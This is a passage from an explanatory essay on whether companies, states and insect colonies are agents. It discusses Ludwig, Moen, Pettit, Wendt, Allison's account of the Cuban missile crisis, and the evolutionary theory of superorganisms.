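"The company signed the contract" is harder, because most members of the company were nowhere near the document. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains such sentences by the way one person's act can count as something another person or group does. Suppose the company's head of purchasing signs a contract with a self-employed roofer. The analysis then goes as follows:

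1. The head of purchasing writes a name at the bottom of a page.
2. The writing is a signature because people follow certain "constitutive rules", which are rules that an activity can't exist without. Chess has such rules. Robert's Rules of Order for meetings are different, because people could hold meetings without them. Without rules about agreements there would be ink on the page but no contract.
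3. The signature counts as the company's because the head of purchasing has a "status role", a function that someone can perform only if the people involved accept that they have it. The board may have authorised the chief executive to give others signing powers, and the chief executive then gave them to the head of purchasing. Ludwig calls this a chain of authorisation.
4. The roofer accepts the arrangement too, and recognises that the head of purchasing is acting in that role.
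5. The other members contribute by accepting the company's structure. A clerk who joined last week had no part in the original appointments, but accepted them on taking the job, much as people accept contracts without reading the fine print.

On this analysis, "signed" means something different when applied to the company than when applied to its head of purchasing. The head of purchasing makes the mark, and the members together make it a binding company signature through the arrangements they accept. English sometimes has separate verbs for the two meanings. For example, the Senate ratifies a treaty and the United States enters into it, or a lawyer signs the papers and the client sells the house. When one verb has both meanings, the company can seem to have done the same thing as its employee, even though it has no hand to sign with.

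If the head of purchasing chose the roofer without anyone else knowing, Ludwig would say that the company intentionally had its roof repaired but did not intentionally hire that roofer, except in the sense that its proxy did. He also distinguishes proxies from people who merely act in someone's name. When a court-appointed guardian sells a child's property, the child hasn't sold anything, because the child never authorised the guardian.

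The fifth step is the weakest. The clerk contributes very little, and someone who joined under coercion or is only going through the motions contributes even less. Ludwig leaves those last two cases to other work. But he argues that even if some members contribute nothing, the arrangement "does not require a group level agent". It would only follow that some members can represent the group without help from the rest.

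An older objection is that statements about groups can't mean the same as statements about individuals. D. E. Cooper pointed out in *Collective Responsibility* (1968) that people who hold a group responsible often can't name the individuals, and that naming them would change the meaning even if they could. There may be exceptions, since a schoolmaster who blames the Third Form for his grey hair may be referring to Johnny, Mike and Charlie. The objection is a good one against replacing "the company" with a list of names, but it is weaker against Ludwig's analysis, because that analysis refers to whoever the members and office-holders are.

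Like French, Ludwig explains how rules turn individual acts into corporate ones, but he draws the opposite conclusion. If his analysis works, the truth of "the company signed the contract" is not enough to show that the company is an agent. However, the analysis doesn't answer List's argument, which rests on what we need in order to explain a company's behaviour over time.

### Where acts begin, and who deserves blame

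The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objects to group agency because, he argues, a company's acts never originate in the company. He holds that an act originates in whoever forms the intention and carries it out by moving a body under their direct control. A company has no mind in which to form an intention and no body to move. It can shape its members' intentions, as Fourie notes in summarising the argument, but its acts still begin with those members.

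Velasquez's *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) argues that individual members are always causally responsible for any corporate act, and that companies only ever have "as-if" intentions. People ascribe these intentions either descriptively, because the company behaves rather like a person with intentions, or prescriptively, as when the law requires everyone to treat a company as if it had intended something.

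Realists can accept the first thesis, since they agree that companies act only through people. The second depends on what an intention is, and Velasquez reserves real intentions for conscious minds. By that standard the bottle-lifting robot has none either, so the argument will not persuade anyone who accepts List's three conditions or Dennett's intentional stance. But those who think agency requires consciousness can get from there to individualism in a few steps.

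H. D. Lewis objected on moral grounds in *Collective Responsibility* (1948), where he took it as especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. He called group responsibility a "barbarous notion" and thought it would be better to abandon moral responsibility altogether than to return to that notion. He argued that if people literally shared responsibility, praise and blame would fall on everyone alike, and one person's conduct would no longer differ morally from another's.

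Lewis knew that institutions punish groups. A teacher who can't find the culprits may punish a whole class, and states impose sanctions and reparations on whole nations, including children not yet born. He thought such measures were sometimes useful but didn't make the innocent guilty, because legal liability is different from moral guilt.

This is a strong argument against blaming a clerk for what the board did, but a weaker one against blaming the company, because a realist can say that the company bears its own guilt, none of which passes to the clerk. Velasquez replies that punishing a company always hurts its members, some of whom may be innocent. But Lewis himself observed that most punishment harms innocent people, such as a prisoner's family, so harm to innocent members is no special reason to think that companies are never guilty.

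The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* separates the claim that groups can't form intentions from the claim that they can't be blameworthy. Lewis could be right that companies can't be blameworthy even if they are agents.

### The redundancy argument

If the attitudes, roles and interactions of a company's members explain everything it does, then attributing attitudes to the company itself adds nothing, and we should not do it. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) bases this argument on a principle he takes from Dennett, that we should credit a system with no more intelligence or rationality than we need to understand its behaviour.

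Moen accepts that a group sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject, but he denies that the group therefore controls what it thinks. Whoever sets the agenda may have control, for example by choosing whether the judges in the contract case vote on the premises or on the verdict. Ordinary voters also have some control. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes, people can manipulate any procedure that isn't a dictatorship.

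Recall that judge 1 accepts only the contract, judge 2 accepts only the breach, and judge 3 accepts both. If judges 1 and 2 care most about avoiding a finding of liability, they can each vote against the premise they really accept. If each cares most about having the court endorse that premise, they can vote for liability, which commits the court to it. Moen's analysis then gives these results:

| | Judges 1 and 2 care most about their premises | Judges 1 and 2 care most about the verdict |
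|---|---|---|
| Court votes on the premises | Liable | Not liable |
| Court votes on the verdict | Liable | Not liable |

The outcome now depends on what the judges want, not on the court's procedure, and Moen thinks we should explain it that way.

But this depends on the two judges having the same kind of priority. Suppose judge 1 cares most about the contract and judge 2 about the verdict. In a vote on the premises, judge 1 votes honestly and judge 2 pretends to see no breach, so the defendant is not liable. In a vote on the verdict, judge 1 joins judge 3 in voting for liability and the defendant loses, so the procedure again affects the result. Moen can still say that what individuals wanted explains both results, but the explanation has to include the voting rules.

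Moen's other argument concerns false beliefs. Suppose that all three workers in Pettit's example know that electrocution is a serious danger, but two of them want to keep their pay rise. Unsure how the rest of the vote will go, these two vote that the danger is not serious. The company now "believes" something that every member knows to be false. Anyone treating the company as a rational agent would be baffled, because the evidence was plain to everyone. The two workers' motives explain the result. Moen concluded in 2019 that treating groups as agents is reliable only under ideal circumstances.

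The example shows that the approach can fail, but not how often it does. People also hold beliefs that only their hidden motives can explain, and we still treat them as agents. Moen's case is strongest for groups whose members regularly vote strategically, and much weaker for a company whose staff mostly follow its policies.

### What makes the difference

List and Pettit compare a group's members to the neurons in a brain. Many different patterns of neural activity can underlie the same intention, so listing which neurons fired would do little to explain why someone walked to the kitchen. Similarly, many combinations of members' attitudes can underlie the same company policy. Moen replies that members, unlike neurons, have strategies. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether the cause of what a group does should be described in terms of the group or its members.

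The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a general argument for locating causes at the lower level. If the neural facts are enough to produce an action, and the intention depends on those facts, then the intention seems to play no further part in causing the action. An individualist can apply the same argument to a company, with its attitudes in place of the intention and the facts about its members in place of the neural facts.

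List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that being enough to produce an effect isn't the same as being its cause. They think that a cause has to make a difference. For a property F to make a difference to an effect G, two things must hold:

- In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
- In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

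One of their examples is a pigeon that has been trained to peck at all and only red things and pecks at a crimson target. The target's being red made the difference. Its being crimson was enough to produce the peck but didn't make the difference, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Similarly, if patients recover on any dose of at least 150 mg of a drug and on no lower dose, what made the difference to someone who took 150 mg was taking *at least* that much. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, since 200 mg would have worked too, and "more than 50 mg" isn't specific enough.

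List and Menzies write mainly about minds and brains, but say that their conclusions apply more generally. Suppose the directors of the company that closes plants after three years of losses vote seven to two to close one, and one of the seven votes out of dislike for the plant's manager. If that director had voted for closure because of the finance report instead, the exact combination of motives would have been different, but the plant would still have closed. That combination is like the crimson. The company's aim of staying profitable and its belief that the plant won't recover may together be like the red. They made the difference if the company would have closed the plant whenever it had that aim and belief, and would have kept it open otherwise.

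Some decisions fail this test. If the vote was five to four and one director's bad mood decided it, the company could have had the same aim and belief and kept the plant open, so its attitudes don't meet the first condition. In other cases, which List and Menzies call "realisation-sensitive", both the higher-level state and the particular way it came about make a difference, so there are causes at both levels.

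An individualist has a good answer even to the seven-to-two case. Nine directors can vote yes or no in 512 ways, and 256 of those give a majority for closure. The exact pattern of votes may not have mattered, but it did matter that at least five directors voted yes. That is a fact about individuals, just as "at least 150 mg" is a fact about milligrams. The test therefore favours less detailed explanations, but it doesn't show that they must mention a group agent.

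Realists need to look beyond a single vote to strengthen their case. Suppose that a company's board closes one plant by majority vote, its chief executive closes another under delegated powers, and its managers close a third by applying a standing rule. "At least five directors voted yes" explains only the first closure, whereas the company's aim and belief explain all three. An individualist could reply, as with the three boards, that those in charge all treated closure as settled policy. But they would have to explain what makes it the *company's* policy without appealing to the company's attitudes. Ludwig's account of roles and authorisation is the most promising way to do that.

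Individualists have to concede that a group's view isn't a summary of its members' views, that explaining what a group does requires reference to its roles and procedures, and that more detail about the members doesn't always make the cause clearer. Realists, in turn, have to accept that a corporation can act only through individuals, and that even in a well-organised company some decisions depend on who happened to be present.

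### Group agents as fictions

Many individualists would like to keep talking about what companies and states want, and they can do so by treating group agents as useful fictions. In law, the fiction may be deliberate, as in Velasquez's prescriptive "as-if" intentions.

Pettit distinguished three forms of fictionalism, and Moen defends a version of each. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin thought talk of groups as agents was a way to keep discussion brief. Pettit objects that a company's official view may be one that its members reject, so it can't be shorthand for what they think. Moen replies that it may still be shorthand for the outcome of their votes.

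Thomas Hobbes held that a group can speak only through a representative, who may be one person or an assembly whose majority speaks for everyone. Pettit accepts this for a group under a dictator. He thinks Hobbes was wrong about assemblies because, as the discursive dilemma shows, majority votes can contradict each other. Moen agrees that they can, but thinks the individuals who vote and set the agenda still control how the assembly removes the contradiction.

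The third form is common in international relations, where scholars may model one country as wanting to cut its defence spending if it believes a rival will do the same. Many of them regard this as a convenient simplification of what officials think and do. Pettit answers that, on Dennett's account of agency, something is a real agent if modelling it as one works reliably. Moen says this holds only if explanations in terms of individuals can't do as well.

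## Whether a state is an agent

When a newspaper reports that France wants a treaty, "France" could refer to four things. The French *state* is the lasting organisation of offices, laws and armed forces that rules a territory, and it may still owe money that long-dead ministers borrowed. The *government* is the group of people who hold the top offices now. The *nation* consists of people who see themselves as sharing a history, culture or language, wherever they live. The *people* are the citizens, most of whom may not know about the treaty.

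Evidence that a government, a state or a nation is an agent doesn't show that the others are. A cabinet that votes on connected questions faces the discursive dilemma, and by resolving it may come to have views of its own. But if the army ignores the cabinet, the state isn't acting on those views. A government can fall while the state goes on collecting taxes and honouring its treaties. The Kurds are a nation spread across Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and they have no procedure for deciding anything as a whole.

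### Hobbes's artificial person

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) contains the classic account of the state as a person. Hobbes notes that the word "person" comes from the Latin for an actor's mask. A natural person speaks and acts on their own behalf, while an artificial person speaks and acts for someone or something else. Hobbes calls whoever performs the action the "actor" and whoever owns it the "author". When a lawyer signs a contract within a client's instructions, the lawyer is the actor and the client is the author, so the contract binds the client.

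On Hobbes's account, a crowd becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative, which may be a monarch or an assembly. He writes that "it is the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented" that makes the person one. The subjects needn't agree about anything else, but their representative must be able to reach decisions. Hobbes warns that a small assembly with an even number of members will often tie, and that one in which every member has a veto will often be "mute" when most is at stake, especially in war.

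Hobbes distinguished the state from the people who run it. Skinner (2012), in *Hobbes and the purely artificial person of the state*, points to the dedication of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says he is speaking of the "Seat of Power" and not of the men who occupy it.

Hobbes also thought that someone could represent a hospital or a bridge. An overseer can act in the bridge's name to have it maintained, if its owner authorizes this. This raises the question of whether the state is more like the lawyer's client, who has aims of their own, or more like the bridge.

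Pettit reads Hobbes's state as a group agent. The political theorist Sean Fleming, in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, thinks it is like the bridge in Hobbes's example. Fleming points out that Hobbes used "person" inconsistently, sometimes for the one who represents and sometimes for the one represented. On his reading, the state is a person only in the second sense. It is a character, like Robin Hood, and can do nothing unless a sovereign plays the part.

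In *Artificial persons and attributed actions* (2017), Fleming applies this to everyday sentences such as "North Korea conducted a nuclear test". On this account, the sentence identifies the owner of the action, the party responsible for it, just as "she sued her landlord" can be true when a lawyer did all the work. It is not shorthand for what some engineers did, or a description of what a single large agent did. Ludwig's analysis of the company contract similarly explained how such sentences can be true without a group agent.

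Fleming still thinks we need the idea of the state as a person. Treaty obligations would lapse at the next election if they belonged to the government, and as generations died if they belonged to the citizens. The same idea explains why young Greeks pay for what earlier governments borrowed, and why Iraqis paid reparations for a war that a dictator started. Fleming argues that making citizens pay is politically legitimate under certain conditions, though it doesn't meet the standards of justice we apply to individuals.

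This account explains well who is answerable for what, and it shows that debts and treaties don't require states to be agents. But it doesn't address List's argument, which is about explanation. Diplomats predict what states will do every day by asking what those states want, whereas nobody predicts what a bridge will do that way, even though a bridge can have rights and obligations.

### Wendt's three tests

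Scholars of international relations also often write about what states believe, want and fear. In *The state as person in international theory*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2004) observed that most of them, when asked whether they mean this literally, say that states are only "as if" persons. Wendt found it puzzling that a fiction would work so well, and that nobody had replaced it with something more accurate. His "miracle argument" is that if states were not persons, the success of theories that treat them as persons would be a miracle.

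Wendt considers only whether something has the inner organisation of a person, and sets aside whether others recognise it as one. Medieval European courts put animals on trial, with juries and punishments, but this didn't give the animals any understanding of the charges. States can also have recognition without inner organisation, or the reverse. Wendt's examples were Taiwan, which clearly controlled its territory but lacked recognition as a sovereign state, and Somalia, which had recognition but no such control. He applies three tests of inner organisation.

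**Is the state an intentional system?** Wendt's answer is yes. By this he means that it has a lasting identity, beliefs about its surroundings, consistently ordered desires, and the ability to choose rationally in the light of them. His main opponents think that a state's intentions are nothing more than the interlocking intentions of individuals, as in Bratman's account of the trip to Boston. He has several objections:

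- The individuals in question are citizens, and nobody can be a citizen without a state, so the explanation assumes what it was meant to explain.
- A state can intend something that its members don't. Officials may carry out a policy only to avoid conflict or punishment.
- The American intention to invade Iraq didn't depend much on which particular people held it, and a state can keep its identity after every one of its members has been replaced.
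- No individual can wage a war or impose sanctions alone. Since people can intend only what they can control, these can't simply be individual intentions.

Like Pettit, Wendt holds that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members without being reducible to them. He also considers a stronger view, based on research into how groups think. On a US Navy ship, several sailors each do part of the work of fixing the ship's position. Similarly, no one person knows everything a modern war requires, yet states know how to fight wars. Wendt prefers the stronger view but thinks the weaker one is enough.

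An individualist can accept much of this. A traffic jam depends entirely on drivers and can outlast every car that was in it at the start, but it has no aims. Supplying a large city with food takes knowledge that no single person has, but nobody concludes that the food market is an agent. So Wendt also needs evidence that states pursue aims flexibly. The miracle argument is supposed to supply it, but is only as strong as the case for List's first premise, that explanations in terms of officials and institutions do worse.

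**Is it an organism?** A state is not strictly an organism. Like organisms, states have their own boundaries and history, depend on their parts and shape them, resist decay, and respond selectively to information. But people live on when their state dissolves, as Soviet citizens did, and states don't reproduce genetically. Wendt concludes that states are at most superorganisms, a term biologists use for insect colonies.

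Wendt thinks that if everything is ultimately physical, a state is not conscious. When people call a state angry, it is individuals who feel the anger on its behalf.

### Replies to Wendt

Wendt was answering several critics of his earlier claim that "states are people too". Patrick Jackson argued that social practices make something a person, so there is no inner nature to look for. Wendt cited the animal trials against this view, arguing that no amount of social practice could make a pig understand a court. Iver Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, argued that the comparison with living things draws attention to states as ready-made objects and away from the relations that create them. Wendt replied that organisms have to keep producing their own boundaries, so the comparison directs attention to exactly that process.

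Colin Wight's position is halfway between the two sides. According to Wendt, Wight agrees that we can't reduce a state to its members but thinks that we can reduce its intentions to theirs. A state's constitution, ministries and archives can be compared to a road network. The network is more than the people who use it, outlasts them and affects where they go, but only the people have destinations in mind.

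One weakness of the comparison with roads is that a road network has no procedure for choosing a destination, whereas a state may have several. When a foreign ministry follows a settled policy that none of its current staff chose, Wight has to explain whose intention the ministry is carrying out. He could say that the staff intend to follow the policy, as individualists say about companies, and the argument would then continue as it did for the closed plants.

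Wight (2009), in *Agency*, also suggests why scholars have been slow to examine the question. If states aren't agents, international relations might just be political theory applied to a larger area, and the discipline would lose its separate identity. Its members therefore have a professional reason to believe in state agency, but that reason isn't evidence for it. According to Braun (2019) in *Rethinking agency in International Relations*, Wight complained that writers sometimes change what they attribute agency to within a single sentence.

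*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) raises a simpler objection. It questions whether any real state is ever the perfect corporate agent that Wendt describes, and says we should be suspicious of one that was. This doesn't refute Wendt, since people aren't perfect agents either, but it suggests asking how far a particular state is an agent rather than whether "the state" in general is one.

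### Why Pettit thinks a state needs one voice

Pettit approaches the question through the state's function, which he argues in *The State* (2023) is to maintain a coercive, territorial system of law under which citizens know roughly where they stand with one another and with their rulers. To show this, he asks what people of roughly equal power would probably create. His example is the English barons, whose terms King John accepted in Magna Carta in 1215. No baron could rule the others by force, so each stood to gain from laws that also limited the king.

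Pettit argues that a state should be organised as a group agent, because citizens can't know what to expect from it if parliament permits something and the courts punish it, or if police officers or soldiers go rogue. But a state also needs checks and balances, because officials with unchecked power could too easily serve themselves. Hobbes thought that dividing power would create rival sovereigns and lead to civil war.

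Pettit replies that the sovereign can be the whole system. Suppose one committee proposes laws and another decides whether to enact them. Neither has the final say, but together they produce a single body of law. On his view, it is a mistake to ask which committee is the sovereign, because the two are sovereign only together.

The philosopher Tongdong Bai worries that some institution must still be the ultimate decider. Pettit's two committees show that this isn't always true, but they could also deadlock. In the United States, for example, parts of the federal government close when Congress and the president fail to agree on funding. So a state with divided power can be an agent, but only if the separate bodies usually reach a decision.

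In a 2023 review, Christopher Zurn criticises Pettit for relying on armchair reasoning about how states arise and behave, with little attention to history or comparative politics. This criticism matters more for whether states are agents than for Pettit's account of what they are for. Even if a state must be an agent to do its job, existing states may not be agents, just as many clocks don't keep accurate time. Pettit has also said that existing states do operate as group agents, and an argument about their function can't establish that.

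Pettit's account also helps separate the state from the people, because he distinguishes three senses of "the people". The first is the separate residents of a territory, who can't act together, unlike the second, the citizens organised as a state. The third is the citizens as they coordinate in obeying the laws and filling the offices, and so keep the state going. Pettit thinks that the American people in this third sense replaced their constitution in 1787, and that they acted together without being a group agent, like the rescuers on the beach.

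### Treating a state as one rational actor

Researchers often model a state as a single decision-maker and ignore what happens inside it. They list its options, rank the possible outcomes by how well they serve its aims, work out what it believes others will do, and predict that it will choose the option it expects to turn out best.

Take two rival states that must each decide whether to arm. Each would most like to be the only one armed and would least like to be the only one unarmed. Both prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race. If 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, with state A's number first, their rankings look like this:

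| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by arming whether B disarms (4 rather than 3) or arms (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both arm, although both would have preferred that neither did. The explanation doesn't mention any president, general or parliament, and it would still apply if all of them were replaced by others with the same priorities.

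The political scientist Graham Allison pointed out that, with such models, an imaginative analyst can find aims that make any pattern of behaviour look optimal. This weakness, which utility functions share, was one of his reasons for looking inside the state.

### The Cuban missile crisis explained three ways

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy and a group of advisers debated in secret for most of a week, then announced a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains these events with three models.

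The first treats each state as one rational actor. On this view, the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba because that was a quick and cheap way to narrow the United States' large lead in missiles that could reach the other side's territory. Allison thought this fitted the evidence better than the idea that the Soviet Union only wanted to protect Cuba, since troops would have done that with less risk. The blockade also makes sense as a rational choice, because it was stronger than a protest, less dangerous than an attack, and left the next move to Khrushchev.

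But some details are hard to explain with this model. A state that wanted to surprise its rival would surely have hidden the missile sites. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but then left the sites uncamouflaged and laid them out in patterns that American analysts recognised from photographs of Soviet territory.

Allison's second model treats a state as a collection of large organisations that follow established routines. Different Soviet organisations handled shipping the missiles to Cuba and building the launch sites. The construction crews built the sites without camouflage, as they did at home, where they had never needed it. They were somewhat like the sphex wasp, which also keeps to its routine when circumstances change.

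Routines mattered on the American side too. Officials decided on 4 October to send a plane over western Cuba, but it didn't fly until 14 October, partly because the CIA and the Air Force disagreed about whose pilot should go. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a small "surgical" strike on the missiles alone, but the Air Force had planned a much larger attack of hundreds of flights, and couldn't promise that even this would destroy every missile. That made a blockade more attractive. The second model doesn't explain well why either side's leaders wanted to do anything about missiles in Cuba.

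In the third model, decisions result from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and views. Kennedy had publicly warned in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, so doing nothing would have hurt him politically. He leaned toward an air strike at first, and the military chiefs favoured an attack. His brother Robert compared a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for a blockade. With different people involved, the United States might have bombed Cuba. But applying the model requires detailed evidence about who wanted what, and Allison had little of that for the Soviet leadership.

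Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that this approach makes presidents look weaker than they are. A president chooses most of the important advisers and decides which issues to take charge of, so on those issues the president's own values may explain the decisions better than the bargaining does. If so, the agent may have been Kennedy, acting through his staff, rather than the state.

Allison's study is weaker evidence against state agency than people often assume, because only the third model explains events mainly through individuals. The second replaces the state with several smaller groups, and anyone who doubts that the Soviet Union had aims should also doubt that its rocket forces did. The models also answer somewhat different questions. A Soviet aim of catching up in missiles could explain why missiles were in Cuba at all, while the construction routine explains why they were so easy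 to spot.

### Whether states usually decide rationally

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato's *How States Think* (2023) defends the assumption behind the first model. It argues that most states act rationally most of the time, according to a review by the historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023). Mearsheimer and Rosato call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how international politics works and results from proper deliberation, so a rational policy can still end in disaster. According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, they judge Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine more rational than the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

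Roberts thinks most historians would consider the thesis common sense. Political psychologists have been more critical. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) argues that the book misrepresents their field, because psychologists who revise particular assumptions about how leaders reason aren't claiming that leaders are irrational. The article also finds conceptual problems in the idea of a "credible theory". One difficulty is that somebody has to decide which theories count, and a generous list would make almost any policy rational. Mearsheimer and Rosato answered their critics in *Homo Theoreticus* (2024) and explained why they find earlier work on the rational actor assumption unsatisfactory.

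Even if they are right about rationality, it doesn't follow that states are agents. If Vladimir Putin alone decided to invade Ukraine, the quality of the reasoning is evidence about Putin rather than the Russian state. Deliberation among many officials is better evidence for state agency, because it can produce a policy that none of them would have chosen alone. Frequent irrationality wouldn't show that states aren't agents either, since people often reason badly and are still agents.

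### What makes one state more of an agent than another

A state needs a working procedure for reaching decisions. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could veto everything a session of parliament had agreed. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. Hobbes had warned about such a "mute" assembly a century earlier. Wendt similarly considers the European Union less capable of agency than a state because it has institutions but no central authority comparable to a state's.

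A state's aims and commitments also have to survive changes of government. France had more than twenty governments between 1946 and 1958, yet work toward an atomic bomb continued through several of them, and the country tested one in 1960 under a new constitution. This looks like a lasting aim of the French state, but it could also have been the aim of the small circle of officials and scientists who did much to keep the project going. We could tell the difference by asking whether the project would have continued if others had replaced them.

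A dictatorship may decide quickly but have little continuity. If every policy depends on what one ruler wants and the next ruler starts over, it is simpler to treat each ruler, rather than the state, as the agent.

Finally, a state has to control its own officials. On 27 October 1962, while Khrushchev was looking for a way out of the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. In Fleming's sense, the Soviet Union owned that action and was responsible for it. But nobody had decided on it through any procedure for making Soviet policy, and it raised the risk of the war Khrushchev was trying to avoid.

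## Ant and bee colonies: when evolution makes a group act as one

In a honeybee colony, tens of thousands of workers build combs, keep the young warm and bring home food, though almost none of them has offspring of her own. If the colony acts as one, it does so because of evolution, since it has no board or constitution and its members can't accept a role the way Ludwig's clerk does on joining a company.

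Honeybees are eusocial, which means adults care for the young together, generations overlap, and some members breed while the others rarely or never do. All ants and termites are eusocial, as are some bees and wasps, a few aphids, beetles and thrips, some shrimps that live inside sponges, and naked mole-rats.

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared ant colonies with bodies in the early twentieth century. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* recounts that he likened the queen to an egg cell and the different kinds of worker to tissues. He could find no purpose in the colony beyond surviving until it could produce more colonies. *Revising the Superorganism* lists his more specific reasons for treating a colony as an individual: it stays together, it develops, and in some species the colony itself reproduces. Biologists still call such colonies superorganisms. But Wheeler's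 comparison doesn't explain why workers serve the colony.

### Why a worker gives up having young

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so a gene that makes its bearer sterile ought to disappear. The biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 how it can spread. A worker's relatives are likely to carry the same gene, and if her help lets them have enough extra young, more copies of the gene reach the next generation than if she had bred. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when

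rb > c

- c is the cost, the number of offspring the helper gives up.
- b is the benefit, the number of extra offspring that the relative has because of the help.
- r is relatedness, a measure of how much more likely than chance the two are to share a gene. It is 1 for identical twins, 0.5 for full siblings, 0.125 for cousins and about 0 for strangers.

If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is greater than 1, so selection favours the sacrifice. Selection would not favour the same sacrifice for a cousin, because rb would be 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1.

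Insect workers usually help their mother, so the young they rear are their brothers and sisters. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) explains that helping spreads in this case if the number of extra siblings, multiplied by the worker's relatedness to siblings, exceeds the number of offspring she loses, multiplied by her relatedness to offspring.

In ants, bees and wasps, these figures depend on an unusual way of determining sex. Fertilised eggs become females, with two sets of genes, and unfertilised eggs become males, with only their mother's set. Because a father has only one set, full sisters share all his genes and half their mother's, which makes their relatedness 0.75. A worker's relatedness to a brother is only 0.25. If the colony rears equal numbers of sisters and brothers, the average is 0.5, the same as her relatedness to her own offspring.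 A worker whose mother mated once therefore passes on more genes by helping if she can rear slightly more siblings than offspring, say five instead of four. If the queen mated with ten males, most workers are half-sisters, the average drops to about 0.275, and a worker would have to rear more than seven siblings to make up for four offspring.

### Unity of purpose

Biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent pursuing survival or reproduction, with its traits as strategies. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking" and argues that it works only where there is unity of purpose, meaning that the traits all serve one goal. If some of a wasp's organs helped her reproduce and others helped a rival reproduce, there would be no answer to what the wasp was trying to achieve. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical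 Reviews, Okasha thinks that organisms generally meet this condition, while genes and groups meet it less readily.

Unity of purpose doesn't make something an agent in List's sense. In Pettit's example, a sunflower's roots, leaves and turning stem all help it reproduce, so it has unity of purpose, but Pettit denies that it is an agent. Reproduction is what Ngo would call the sunflower's design objective, and the plant needn't represent that objective or anything else. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha asks whether statements about such goals report objective facts, reflect a human bias or are just a valuable heuristic. Gardner (2019), a biologist writing about Okasha's book, stresses their value to researchers. Most people fail certain logic puzzles but solve them at once when someone restates them in terms of agents with goals, so a biologist who thinks about what an animal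 "wants" may notice patterns that would be hard to see in a table of gene frequencies.

That is a good reason to talk this way, but Moen's fictionalists give the same reason for talking about what companies want. Evolutionary theory can help settle whether the traits of a colony's members serve a single goal. Biologists have to use experiments, such as those on how colonies pick a nest, to answer the separate question of whether the colony takes in information and uses it to choose flexibly.

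### When a group's traits serve the group

Groups can compete with one another without becoming agents. Suppose one group of ten animals has eight helpers and two shirkers, and another has two helpers and eight shirkers. In the first group, each helper leaves 3 offspring and each shirker 4. In the second, each helper leaves 1 and each shirker 2. Helpers do worse than shirkers within both groups, but the first group produces 32 young and the second only 18. If offspring take after their parents, helpers rise from 50% of the population to 52%.

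Now suppose that shirkers leave slightly more offspring, 5 each in the helpful group and 3 each in the other. The helpful group still produces more young, 34 against 26, but helpers fall to 43% of the population. Someone who compared only the groups' output would have predicted that the share of helpers would rise.

Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), separate these two effects with an equation due to George Price. It splits the change in a gene's frequency into a part that comes from selection between groups and a part that comes from selection within them:

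change = Cov(group's success, gene's frequency in the group) + average within-group Cov(member's success, member's genes)

"Cov" stands for covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. In the example, the first term is positive and the second is negative.

Earlier writers had often called any trait that spread through selection between groups a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen set a higher standard. They describe the group as an agent with a set of possible strategies, which are its possible physical and behavioural traits, and one aim, which is to maximise its reproductive success. They then check whether this description correctly predicts what natural selection does to the genes. Six links between the two have to hold:

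| Link | Members are clones | No competition inside the group | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every group does as well as possible, no gene changes in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| If every group does as well as possible, no new rare gene can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, no gene changes in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, some new gene could spread | Yes | No | No |
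| If groups differ, genes spread in proportion to their association with group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| If nothing is changing and no new gene could spread, every group is doing as well as possible | Yes | No | No |

All six links hold for clones because selection can't act within a group whose members have identical genes. Four hold when members differ genetically but have the same expected success. The other two fail in that case because an improvement may require several members to carry the new gene, and a rare gene usually appears in only one member of a group. If members differ genetically and also compete, none of the links is guaranteed.

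Any system can be described as maximising some utility function if the function is chosen to fit its behaviour. Gardner and Grafen fix the aim before looking at what the group does, so the claim that a colony maximises its reproductive success can turn out false. They accept that no real group is entirely free of internal selection. But the theory that individual organisms are well designed also relies on an idealisation, since some genes get into more than the expected share of eggs or sperm. Gardner and Grafen think the idea of a superorganism is useful where internal competition is negligible, which may be true of honeybees but is clearly not true of most species.

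Their analysis assumed that members start out interchangeable, which a queen and her workers are not. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) instead models a colony in which one queen does all the breeding. All six links still hold, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony is like. If the workers' genes matter, the queen has to be related to the workers, even if only very slightly, because otherwise a gene that makes workers better at their jobs can't reach the next generation.

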